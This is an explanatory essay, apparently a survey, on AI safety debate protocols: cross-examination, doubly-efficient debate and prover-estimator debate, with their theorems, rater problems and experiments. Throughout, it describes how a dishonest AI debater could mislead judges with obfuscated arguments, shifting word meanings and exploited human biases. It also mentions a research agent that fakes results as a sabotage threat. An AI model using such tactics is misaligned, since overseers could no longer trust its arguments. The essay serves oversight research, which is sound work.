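A dishonest debater needs its copies to agree, or the opponent can point out a contradiction. It also needs their answers to be unpredictable, or the opponent can use its predictions to find the flaw. OpenAI's team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of the same person and partners lose if they make different moves. If the partners follow a predictable plan, the other team knows it and can beat it. If they choose independently at random, they match only a third of the time.

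The team thought debate with cross-examination probably has no equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own. Games with forgetful players can lack one. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if both choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper should jump to that side. If she chooses at random each time, her choices clash half the time, and she would do better to stick to one side. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) gives another example with two players and opposed interests.

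The footballer's game would have an equilibrium if she could toss a coin in secret and remember the result. A debater could similarly make private notes before the experimenters copy it. But the NEXP proof requires the debater's opponent to know what the copies will say, and private notes would prevent that.

The proof shows that an honest debater can beat any fixed dishonest strategy it knows, but during training both debaters' strategies keep changing. Without an equilibrium, the dishonest debater may learn a new set of consistent answers each time the honest one learns to attack the old set, and training may never settle on honesty.

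### What experiments have tested

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of this protocol with language models. OpenAI's team wrote that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but did not report how much it improved judges' accuracy. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, because copying a language model at an earlier point in the debate only requires rerunning it on the transcript up to that point.

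*Cross-Examiner* (2025) tests part of the idea by generating follow-up questions designed to reveal contradictions between a language model's answer and its earlier behaviour. The method could help a debater decide what to ask, but the experiments had no opponent and no judge choosing between two answers.

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) had language models cross-examine one another on questions where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. Each model lists its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and gives each a strength from 0 to 1. No claim can be stronger than the weakest item that supports it, so an opponent who undermines a definition, for example by showing that it is unclear, also weakens everything built on it.

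The scoring also favours positions with more claims. A position's score is the average strength of its claims multiplied, by default, by n/(n+1), where n is the number of claims. A position with one claim can score at most 0.5, even if that claim is certain, while one with nine claims can reach 0.9. Using this rule to choose the winner of a debate would replace a bias towards short cases with a bias towards long ones.

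### Two senses of "blameworthy"

A debater can use the word "blameworthy" for the same trick as "the iceberg". Suppose the "yes" debater argues that the drunk driver who killed a child is more blameworthy than the one who got home safely, and that whoever is more blameworthy deserves more blame. The first claim has two meanings under Michael Zimmerman's distinction between the scope and degree of responsibility. In his 2002 example, George shoots and kills Henry, while Georg fires at Henrik in the same way but a passing bird stops the bullet. George is to blame for more things than Georg, but not to a greater degree.

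If the "no" debater disputes the first claim, the "yes" debater can ask how anyone could deny that the driver is to blame for a death. If the "no" debater disputes the second, the "yes" debater can say it is true by definition. The short case sounds unanswerable because each claim is obvious on one reading.

The "no" debater can ask a copy of the "yes" debater whether "more blameworthy" means to blame for more things or deserving a greater degree of blame. If the copy says "more things", the "no" debater can attack the second claim by using George and Georg to question whether being to blame for more things means deserving more blame. If the copy says "a greater degree", the first claim only restates the answer the "yes" debater is supposed to defend, so the "yes" debater still needs an argument for it, such as Michael Moore's from resentment and guilt.

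Cross-examination works equally well for the "yes" debater, which can ask a copy of its opponent what it meant by "They did exactly the same thing." If it meant that the drivers made the same decision and drove equally carelessly, the claim is true, but it shows that they deserve equal blame only if results don't affect blame. If it meant that they performed all the same acts, the claim would support the conclusion better, but it is false, because only one of them killed somebody.

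### Honest debaters who cannot choose one meaning

An honest debater may have good reason not to choose between the two meanings on offer. A "yes" debater who agrees with Moore could say that the driver deserves more blame precisely because killing the child gives the driver one more thing to answer for. Its copy would answer "both". Another debater might think that "blameworthy" has no single sense and that people use it for a loose mixture of fault, resentment and liability to punishment. The judge could mistake either answer for the evasion that the rules are supposed to expose.

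Further questions would help somewhat. A debater with a settled view of why the word is hard to divide should explain it in much the same way each time, while one that is stalling may not. But a dishonest debater could learn to give the same speech about the vagueness of moral language every time.

Letting debaters choose which answers to quote makes an honest debater more likely to look dishonest. Suppose each copy of an honest debater has a 5% chance of departing from the meaning the copies usually give. If the opponent questions ten copies, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will do so, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. If each copy has a 20% chance, the figure rises to about 89%. The judge, who has to assume that one side never lies, may take the contradiction as proof of dishonesty. Showing the judge how many copies gave each answer would be fairer.

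Questioning the debaters also cannot establish what the original question meant, because the person who asked whether one driver deserves more blame may never have decided between Zimmerman's two senses. People who disagree about whether viruses are alive can often agree on what viruses do and stop using the word "alive". But a judge who has to sentence the two drivers must still decide how to treat them, even if "deserves" turns out to have several meanings.

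Even when both sides use their words consistently, one of them may be wrong. Zimmerman and Moore could answer every question about "blameworthy" without contradicting themselves and still disagree about the drivers. Once the debaters fix the meaning of "the iceberg", a judge can settle the dispute by measuring the water level, but no similar measurement exists for blame. The judge's own values may then decide the debate. In Giovannelli and Kent's experiments, the value system given to the AI adjudicator determined the overall direction of the debates.

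Debaters who give consistent answers can still choose what to emphasise. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict still leaves debaters free to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. For example, a "yes" debater can describe the dead child first and at length without changing what any word means.

Cross-examination may even give simple moral principles a new advantage. A debater who believes that results never affect blame can give the same short answer to every question about results. One who believes that context changes the force of a reason must say that causing a death adds to the drunk driver's blame but not to that of Williams's blameless lorry driver. The two answers are compatible, but explaining why takes space, and the copy has only 200 characters. An opponent who quotes them side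 by side can make a careful position look contradictory.

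## Doubly-efficient debate, where one side writes out every step

The proof of cross-examination's power assumes an honest debater with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set out to design debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and that a judge can decide with very little work. "Doubly-efficient" refers to these two limits on work.

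The motivating example is a model that drafts laws and contracts. Misplaced commas in these have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so anyone training the model would need to know that every passage is right. Paying lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. With a suitable debate, people would need to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract.

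### The judgement oracle

In their 2018 proofs, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program. Nobody can write a program that settles whether a contract clause is fair, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues added a judgement oracle, which stands in for human judgement by answering single yes-or-no questions. Nobody can see how the oracle reaches its answers.

Real people answer the judge's questions to the oracle, whereas a debater predicts their answers from what it learned in training. Only the judge's questions take up people's time, so the debaters can make any number of predictions, though they can also lie about them.

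Complexity theorists had shown that a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful but untrusted machine, but those theorems fail when the work includes calls to a black box such as the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by having two machines compete.

In the doubly-efficient debate model, solving a problem means following a set of instructions in ordinary language. Some steps are mechanical, and others need a human judgement, which the model represents as an answer from an oracle. The right answer to the problem is the one people would reach if they followed all the instructions and answered every question themselves. On a moral question, the oracle therefore stands for what people would say about each step, whether or not they are right.

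### One complete argument, one disputed line

The protocol is simplest if everyone would answer each question in the same way:

1. Alice writes out every step of the argument, ending with her answer.
2. Bob points to one line that he says is wrong, and to the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks the disputed one, consulting the oracle if it needs a human judgement. Alice wins if the line is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

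If Alice's answer is right, she can write an argument with no wrong lines, so Bob has no error to point to. If her answer is wrong, at least one line does not follow from the lines it depends on. Bob can find it by following the instructions himself, which takes him about as long as solving the problem honestly. Extra computing power doesn't help Alice hide the mistake, because she must break her argument into steps small enough for a person to judge. Obfuscated arguments worked because a debater could stop at large subclaims that neither side was able to check.

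Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give an efficient version of the older method of repeated halving. In that version, the judge has to read Alice's result at every midpoint, which takes a long time if the calculation needs a lot of memory. A judge who can look up single lines in a complete argument avoids that reading.

*Debate is efficient with your time* works out how little the judge has to read. It treats the argument as a circuit of two-input logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's output for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit of n gates, this comes to log₂(n) + 3 bits.

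For an argument with a million steps, log₂(size) is about 20, so the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 of which only specify where to look. For a trillion steps, the judge would read about 43 bits. The judge can't read much less than this, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read could lower that minimum by at most three bits.

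These figures cover only what the judge reads from the transcript, not the number of people the judge may have to consult. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists as an open problem how much work questions about human values would add.

### Stating how many people would agree

People often disagree about a question, so the main protocol lets the oracle give different answers at different times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of each answer as coming from a person chosen at random. If three quarters of people would say yes, the oracle says yes with a probability of 75%. Alice can no longer write down a single correct answer for each step, so she states a probability:

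1. At each step, Alice states the probability that a rater would say yes, given the earlier lines that matter.
2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is no higher than Alice's probability, they record a yes for that step. Otherwise they record a no. The argument continues from there.
3. Bob may stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If he does, the judge puts that one question to many raters. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure, and Bob wins if it isn't.
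5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides it.

A debater who controlled the random number could choose the answers that suited its case. Each debater therefore asks a separate copy of the other for a number, and they add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the copies answer 0.62 and 0.55, the total is 1.17, so the result is 0.17. As long as one copy chooses at random and the other can't see its choice, neither side can influence the result.

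Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. The plan also includes a method for combining the results and looking for reasons why they differ. Much of this is routine, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement.

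Alice carries out the plan, quoting from each study to justify her decisions. Suppose she leaves one study out and says that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in it. Bob stops the debate. The raters then get only the question about this study, so the judge does not have to review the literature. If very close to 75% of them see the flaw, Alice wins. If 40% or 90% do, she loses because her figure was wrong, even though at 90% most raters agree with her about the study.

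The researcher could also ask about caffeine without supplying a plan. Alice would then write one and justify each part, and Bob could also dispute any step of the justification.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem applies to questions on which the raters' answers clearly favour one conclusion. If people followed all the instructions, with a new rater for each judgement, they would have to reach "yes" more than two thirds of the time when the right answer is yes, and less than one third of the time when it is no.

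When Alice is honest and her answer is right, she wins with a probability of at least 3/5, whatever Bob does (completeness). When her answer is wrong and Bob is honest, she wins with a probability of at most 2/5, whatever she does (soundness). Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes errors less likely. If each debate gives the right result 60% of the time, the majority result of 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time.

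The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument. The number of raters grows with the square of K, a measure of how sensitive the answer is to small changes in what raters say, but not with the argument's length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* covers the winning probabilities and the number of questions each side asks the oracle, but not the rest of the computing time. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step."

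The guarantee covers only the verdict, so it does not limit the choice among true arguments that Holland and colleagues warned about.

### How small errors add up

Alice can't predict raters' views perfectly, and the judge can't measure them exactly. So a dishonest Alice could change each probability in a million-step argument by an amount too small to detect, and together the changes might reverse the answer.

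The constant K limits how much changes in the raters' answers can affect the final answer. The instructions are K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of a "yes" by at most δ on every question the raters might get changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most K times δ. If K is 2, a shift of at most one percentage point on each question moves the final probability by at most two points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no survey. A few wrong answers hardly affect the average, but a single wrong answer changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even. They think a statistic that one error can change so completely is almost meaningless, and that a debate protocol is little worse for being unable to compute it.

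Many ordinary arguments lie between these extremes. Suppose the instructions are to ask a different rater about each of ten premises, and to accept the conclusion only if all ten say yes. If the share of raters who agree with each premise falls by one percentage point, the chance of acceptance can fall by almost ten points, so K can be as high as 10. If the instructions were instead to ask about one of the ten premises, chosen at random, and go by that answer alone, K would be 1.

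A long chain in which every step must hold is therefore harder to check than a short one, even though the judge looks at only one step in each. The number of raters needed grows with K², so the ten-premise case may need 100 times as many as a case where K is 1. In the worst case, K is about as large as the number of steps. The protocol saves the judge work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

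### Twenty million ratings for one step

The theorem promises a "constant" number of human judgements, which means that the number stays the same as the argument gets longer. It can still be very large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first set d to 150K, rounded up, and then have the judge collect this many ratings of the disputed step:

192 × d² × ln(100)

When K is 1, d is 150, and the formula gives 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million ratings. The judge rejects Alice's figure if it differs from the raters' by 1/(4d), which here is about 0.17 percentage points. In the caffeine example, about 20 million raters would assess the same study, and Alice would lose if she claimed that 75% of them would find a clear flaw and 75.2% did. With ten premises and a K of 10, the judge would need about two billion ratings.

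The formula gives a higher number of ratings than necessary. A standard normal approximation suggests that about two million would be precise enough for the proof when K is 1. The Lean version uses different constants from the paper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. But telling 75.0% from 75.2% takes many ratings whatever the constants are.

For most arguments, skipping the debate would be easier. If people followed the instructions once, asking one rater for each judgement, they would get the right answer more than two thirds of the time, which beats the theorem's guarantee of 3/5. With the paper's constants, the debate saves human effort only if the argument contains more than about 20 million judgements. Developers could give up the guarantee and use far fewer raters, but Bob would then catch only large misstatements. With a sample of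 100 raters, for example, a true rate of 75% could easily come out anywhere between 67% and 83%.

The honest debater's task is demanding too. When K is 1, the proof requires Alice to predict the raters' agreement to within 1/1,200, less than a tenth of a percentage point. She does this by simulating raters, which takes about 80 million simulated answers per step for an argument with a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict people, and leave open whether rougher predictions would be enough.

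### The full argument has to exist

Alice also needs an argument that people could check from beginning to end if they had the time. Someone who drafts a contract can usually explain each clause, but an AI system may reach an answer by a shortcut that it can't explain in steps a person could judge. A translation model, for example, may choose a word because of patterns in billions of sentences. A complete justification might have to cover a large part of those sentences, which no debater could write out.

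Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They note that the original form of debate can settle PSPACE problems whose full arguments are far too long to write down, but that it is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. They ask whether an intermediate protocol could let the honest debater work efficiently without a complete human-checkable argument.

Even the long argument about the two drunk drivers would fit on a page. The difficulty is knowing what the raters' answers about each step would mean.

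### When raters split over the Control Principle

Suppose Alice argues that the two drivers deserve equal blame. Raters accept almost every step of her case, but only 75% accept the Control Principle, which limits blame to what people control. Alice writes "75%" beside that step. Bob may have an excellent argument that the principle is false, but he can't win with it, because the judge will check only whether 75% of raters accept the principle, not whether it is true.

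The same percentage can describe different situations. Raters may disagree about a caffeine study because some read it more carefully or know more about statistics, and more time would probably bring them closer together. On the Control Principle, three quarters of the raters may be firmly in favour and the rest firmly against. The oracle gives the same result for this split as for a population in which everyone is unsure and says yes three times out of four.

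The percentage also depends on who the raters are. Suppose 90% of one group accept the Control Principle and 30% of another do. Overall agreement is 75% if three quarters of the raters come from the first group, and 60% if the groups are the same size. If everything else in Alice's case is certain, the theorem applies at 75%, which is above the two-thirds threshold, and she should win. At 60% the theorem guarantees nothing, so changing only who is recruited can change whether the protocol can settle the question.

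Long arguments are more likely to fall into this gap. If 95% of raters would accept each step and a single rater judges each step, a ten-step argument succeeds only about 60% of the time. This is the same rate as with a judge of limited attention, and it gives the shorter case the same advantage, although here the cause is disagreement among the raters.

The instructions could remove the shorter argument's advantage by having 101 raters judge each step and following the majority. A step with 95% support would then pass almost every time, so a ten-step argument would do about as well as a two-step one. But a step with 75% support would also pass almost every time, and one with 60% support would pass about 98% of the time. The people who reject the Control Principle would therefore have almost no influence on the verdict.

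Majority voting also makes the result very sensitive to small changes in raters' views when they are closely split. If they are evenly divided, a shift of one percentage point in their views changes the chance of a majority among 101 raters by about eight points. K is then at least 8, so the judge needs at least 64 times as many ratings as when K is 1.

An argument can win a majority at every step even though no rater accepts all of it. Suppose a case has four premises, the raters form four equal groups, and each group rejects a different premise. Every premise then has 75% support, so all four pass and the conclusion follows. The organisers could avoid this by asking each rater about the whole argument, but raters would then have to follow all of it, which the protocol was supposed to spare them.

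Whoever writes the instructions has to choose among these rules, and the choice is partly moral. Perhaps a firm minority should be able to block a premise, or should count in proportion to its size, or should simply be outvoted. The theorem applies under any of these rules as long as the answers are clear enough, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

### When raters make the same mistake

Asking more people reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct errors that most of them share. One such error is hindsight bias, which led Kneer and Machery's participants to judge the unlucky mother more negligent. If raters make the same error about the drunk driver who killed a child, it will remain even if 20 million of them are asked.

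The protocol also rewards Alice for predicting the mistake, because an honest debater in this theory accurately predicts what raters will say, including their errors. Suppose 70% of raters would call that driver more negligent than the other, but only 30% would do so after comparing the two cases carefully. If the raters will see only one case, Alice has to write "70%". If she writes "30%", Bob can stop the debate and win.

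When presenting their work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed such biases as a problem for future research, since debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. In their paper, they ask whether debate could still work if the oracle's errors were limited in number or fell on random questions, but they do not answer this.

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. They assume that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose any set of questions up to that fraction, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the raters' answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions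 of that size.

This would be hard on either side of the dispute about the drivers. Questions about the Control Principle are a tiny fraction of all the questions people might answer, so Bob could overwrite them all. If Alice's case depends on the principle, she loses, even if the principle is true and the raters accept it. If she argued the other side, Bob could do the same to the claim that results add to blame. She would need several independent arguments for her answer, too many for Bob to overwrite.

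Wei Dai made a similar objection in the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, using the question of whether a given program ever stops running. The questions relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could rewrite every answer that Alice needed. Dai assumed that Bob chooses his set after seeing what the debate is about.

The proposal also depends on which questions the fraction refers to. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters learn to steer debates towards the other 1%. UK AISI points out that the protocol would then be unsafe even though the assumption about ordinary questions was true. Moral philosophers work with many cases that most people never have to judge, such as Hartman's drunk driver whose car won't start.

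Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no independent source of right answers. One reply was to compare the raters with larger teams of experts who have more time. Another was to raise ε until the debates stopped making progress, then lower it a little. Extra time and expertise should help people judge whether a caffeine study is flawed, but they may help less with the drivers, since Zimmerman and Moore are both experts on the subject and still disagree.

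Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate has as one of its main assumptions that human answers are reliable. They restrict the safety case to questions about AI research, partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias on those questions.

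## Putting probabilities on subclaims in prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate works only if Alice can write out her whole argument. In recursive debate she doesn't have to, because the debaters follow a single branch, but Bob must then know which branch contains the mistake. In an obfuscated argument, neither side can find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras keep the single branch and give Bob an easier job. He states how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of choosing one to attack, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

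Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The game is still zero-sum, but Bob has no answer of his own to defend. The June 2025 preprint contained an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

### How a debate runs

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice gets a small opening reward in proportion to the probability Bob gave her answer.
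2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into q subclaims, with a rule that both sides accept for combining them.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. These figures imply a probability for each subclaim and, through the rule, a new probability for the claim itself.
5. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice named, she wins the difference multiplied by the stake for that round. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount. If she called the earlier figure about right, nobody wins anything.
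6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
7. After d splits, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

In steps 1 and 5 the protocol really draws random answers from Bob's probabilities, but the average payoffs are the same.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ measures how much small errors in the subclaims can change the conclusion. With three splits and a ρ of 3, the opening reward is at most 1/81. The stakes then rise to 1/27, 1/9 and 1/3 over the next three rounds, and to 1 for the human verdict.

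### Why hiding an error stops paying

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post presenting the protocol, gives the example of reviewing a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, though neither the reviewer nor the programmer could point to one. Under the older rules, a reviewer who can't find a bug loses, but an estimator can give the code a low probability of working without finding one.

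The same thing happens with RSA-2048, a composite number that nobody can factor. Suppose Alice says it is prime. Bob runs a fast test and gives her claim a probability of almost zero, so she gets almost no opening reward. She then divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges, chosen so that each seems equally likely to contain a factor, and makes ten subclaims of the form "there is no factor in this range". Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false, which is correct, but he can't tell which, so he gives each a 1/10 chance of being false.

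Bob's ten estimates fit his original verdict, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. She has to pick a range and say that his 90% estimate for it is wrong. If she picks blindly and says it is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero. If she splits the range into ten again, Bob gives each new subclaim a 1/100 chance of being false, and the most she can win by choosing a true one falls to 0.01.

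If one of q subclaims is false and nobody can detect which, Bob's probability for a true subclaim is off by only 1/q. To win more, Alice would have to know which subclaim is false, but she designed the argument so that nobody, including her, could know.

The protection depends on Bob knowing roughly what Alice knows. A commenter on the post asked what happens if Alice can find the flaw and Bob can't. Irving replied that in the theory both debaters have the same set of heuristics, as if they were copies of one model. He thought Bob should also be able to look at Alice's thoughts or context, but he expected the protection to fail against a stronger or very different model.

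### What an honest prover can earn

Stability gives a prover with a true claim some protection against an estimator who doubts everything. If an argument has stability ρ, and the estimator's probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most x, then the probability that these estimates imply for the conclusion is wrong by at most ρ times x. A large error about the conclusion therefore requires a fairly large error about at least one subclaim.

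Suppose Alice's claim is true, ρ is 3, and Bob gives the claim a probability of 10%, so he is wrong by 0.9. For his estimates after the first split to fit that 10%, he must be wrong by at least 0.3 about some subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim. After the second split he must be wrong by at least 0.1 about one of the new subclaims, and after the third by at least 0.033. The person then judges that last subclaim at a stake of 1, and Bob loses 0.033.

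He could admit the truth earlier, but he would lose just as much. If he gave honest estimates after the first split, he would contradict his earlier figure by 0.9 at a stake of 1/27, and again lose 0.033. His lie reduced Alice's opening reward by only 0.9/81, or 0.011, so he does better by being honest from the start.

The July 2026 version proves two guarantees:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover's expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has.
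- **Soundness:** for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff below P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

The first guarantee requires that Alice can answer every subclaim and that her argument is stable. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee holds on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ. The second guarantee needs neither condition, and η can be any positive number, though Bob needs more computation when η is smaller.

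The honest prover's guaranteed payoff falls quickly as ρ rises. With three splits, it is 1/1.5⁴ ≈ 0.20 when ρ is 1.5, and 1/3⁴ ≈ 0.012 when ρ is 3. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly with ρ^d, where d is the number of splits. This is about 3 in the first case and 27 in the second, still far better than if Bob picked subclaims at random, when he would need about 1,000 debates to find a single hidden error once with ten subclaims at each of three levels.

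An honest prover whose argument isn't stable has no such protection. Suppose Alice has a true claim but supports it with ten subclaims that must all hold, and each of those with ten more, for three levels in total. Bob can call the claim certainly false while being wrong by only 0.1 about each subclaim at the first level, 0.01 at the second and 0.001 at the third. Alice then earns 0.001 instead of the 0.012 that an argument with a ρ of 3 would have guaranteed her.

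### The mistake in the 2025 theorem

The 2025 version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning Bob's probability for each subclaim given particular answers to the earlier ones. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, meaning his overall probability for each subclaim.

For example, suppose 99 true subclaims support a conclusion by majority vote. Bob says there is a 10% chance that the first is false, and that the others are all true if it is true and all false if it is false. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% probability overall, which is wrong by only 0.1. If his doubts about the subclaims were independent, his probabilities would imply that a majority of them are almost certainly true. But because he says the subclaims are all true or all false together, his probabilities imply a 10% chance that the conclusion is false.

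The old definition covered only estimators whose conditional probabilities were nearly right after every possible sequence of earlier answers. It excluded Bob, who assigned zero probability to 98 true subclaims once the first subclaim came out false, so it gave Alice no guarantee against him.

When they presented the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrated stability with an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim should produce, for example, 95% confidence in the conclusion. No argument can guarantee this if Bob can correlate his doubts about the subclaims. In the 2025 version, ρ was below 1, so errors shrank as they passed up to the conclusion. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and the best an honest prover can hope for is that errors grow slowly. The idea of the protocol survives, but its guarantee now explicitly weakens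 with depth, since each extra level divides the guaranteed payoff by ρ.

### How much work the estimator has to do

Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice, on average, can't tell answers drawn from them apart from the true answers. The proof starts with an estimator that treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's own behaviour can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them so that the test no longer works. It shows that a limited number of adjustments is enough.

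The resulting estimator is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) that may consult Alice's strategy at each step, where n is the length of the question. The notation leaves out a constant factor, so the formula gives only relative sizes. Each extra subclaim makes Bob's circuit a little more than eight times as large, and going from five subclaims to ten multiplies its size by about 65,000.

The cause is the number of true-false combinations, because Bob needs a probability for each one. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and ninety-nine have about 6 × 10²⁹. So q has to be a small constant, even for large questions. Yet a claim is usually more stable when it rests on many pieces of evidence. Alice can arrange the evidence in small groups, but this makes the debate deeper and the guaranteed payoff smaller.

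Fragile arguments also take Bob more computation to check. His margin η must be small compared with the payoff for honesty, and the computation he needs grows with 1/η². With three splits, the payoff is 16 times smaller at a ρ of 3 than at a ρ of 1.5, so keeping η at the same fraction of the payoff takes 256 times as much computation.

Nobody could build Bob by following the proof, because every adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a fairly small estimator exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds one. In the proof, Bob is also constructed to suit a particular Alice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, describe this as a weaker equilibrium than one where honesty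 is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and they expect it to be harder to reach in training.

They also object that the soundness guarantee is an average over many questions. If the conditions for completeness each fail on at most 1% of questions and training gets close enough to equilibrium, the corrected proof limits the prover's wrong answers to less than 5% of questions. Those could be any questions, so if moral questions made up 3% of the total, a prover could get all of them wrong and stay within the limit.

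### Beth Barnes's objection

Barnes, who worked on the experiments in which OpenAI's team found obfuscated arguments, admired the technical work. But in a comment on the post, Barnes wrote that the paper shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down, and called its title a bit misleading.

Barnes had always seen the problem as one of completeness. Judges could already avoid being fooled if they ignored every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is to accept large honest arguments without also accepting obfuscated ones that look the same, and Barnes did not think the new protocol did this for the original examples. Barnes saw two remaining hopes. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because most things an AI system knows have some compact and stable argument behind them. Or a future protocol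 might detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know where to look if it contained a flaw.

Irving agreed and said that UK AISI hoped to run more experiments with human participants and build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, also of UK AISI, pressed Barnes on the point, suggesting that the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about obfuscated arguments.

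Barnes seems right about what remains unsolved, and according to the post itself, the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. The protocol changes which side loses when nobody can find an error. Under the older rules, an honest opponent lost to an obfuscated argument, whereas now an honest prover with a fragile argument loses because the estimator doubts it. This is a real improvement for a developer worried about deception, but a smaller one for someone worried that complex true cases lose to simple ones.

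Barnes also complained that the 2025 definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. The corrected definition allows these arguments, but one with many necessary steps has a high ρ, so its guaranteed payoff is tiny.

### The protocol's place in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. In their sketch, the company would train the agent through debate, and they had prover-estimator debate in mind.

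Buhl and colleagues' argument has four parts: that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing well means being right most of the time, that the agent stays that way during use, and that the remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster. The protocol supports the second part. They explain what "right" means by imagining a process, too large to carry out, that follows every branch of every argument and asks people to judge each one. Debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers by following a single branch.

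Stability matters because the protocol only approximates the full process, and the approximation would be worthless if small errors could change the outcome of that process. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to show that they couldn't, and left the space for that evidence blank. They add that the protocol returns no answer to questions without a stable argument, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

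They also pointed out that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, does not stop a debater from defining a word differently from one subclaim to the next. A prover could therefore bring back the iceberg trick or use "blameworthy" in two senses. They hoped that later protocols would combine the two methods, but they did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines. The 2026 correction has since changed the theorem they were relying on.

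### Training small models to play

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play both roles, which they describe as the first complete test of the protocol. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover tried to support or undermine a proposed answer, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims by majority vote.

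They began with a Llama model of one billion parameters and trained it for up to 100 rounds. They updated the estimator every round to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover every fifth round to increase its reward. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly below zero, and its behaviour hardly changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

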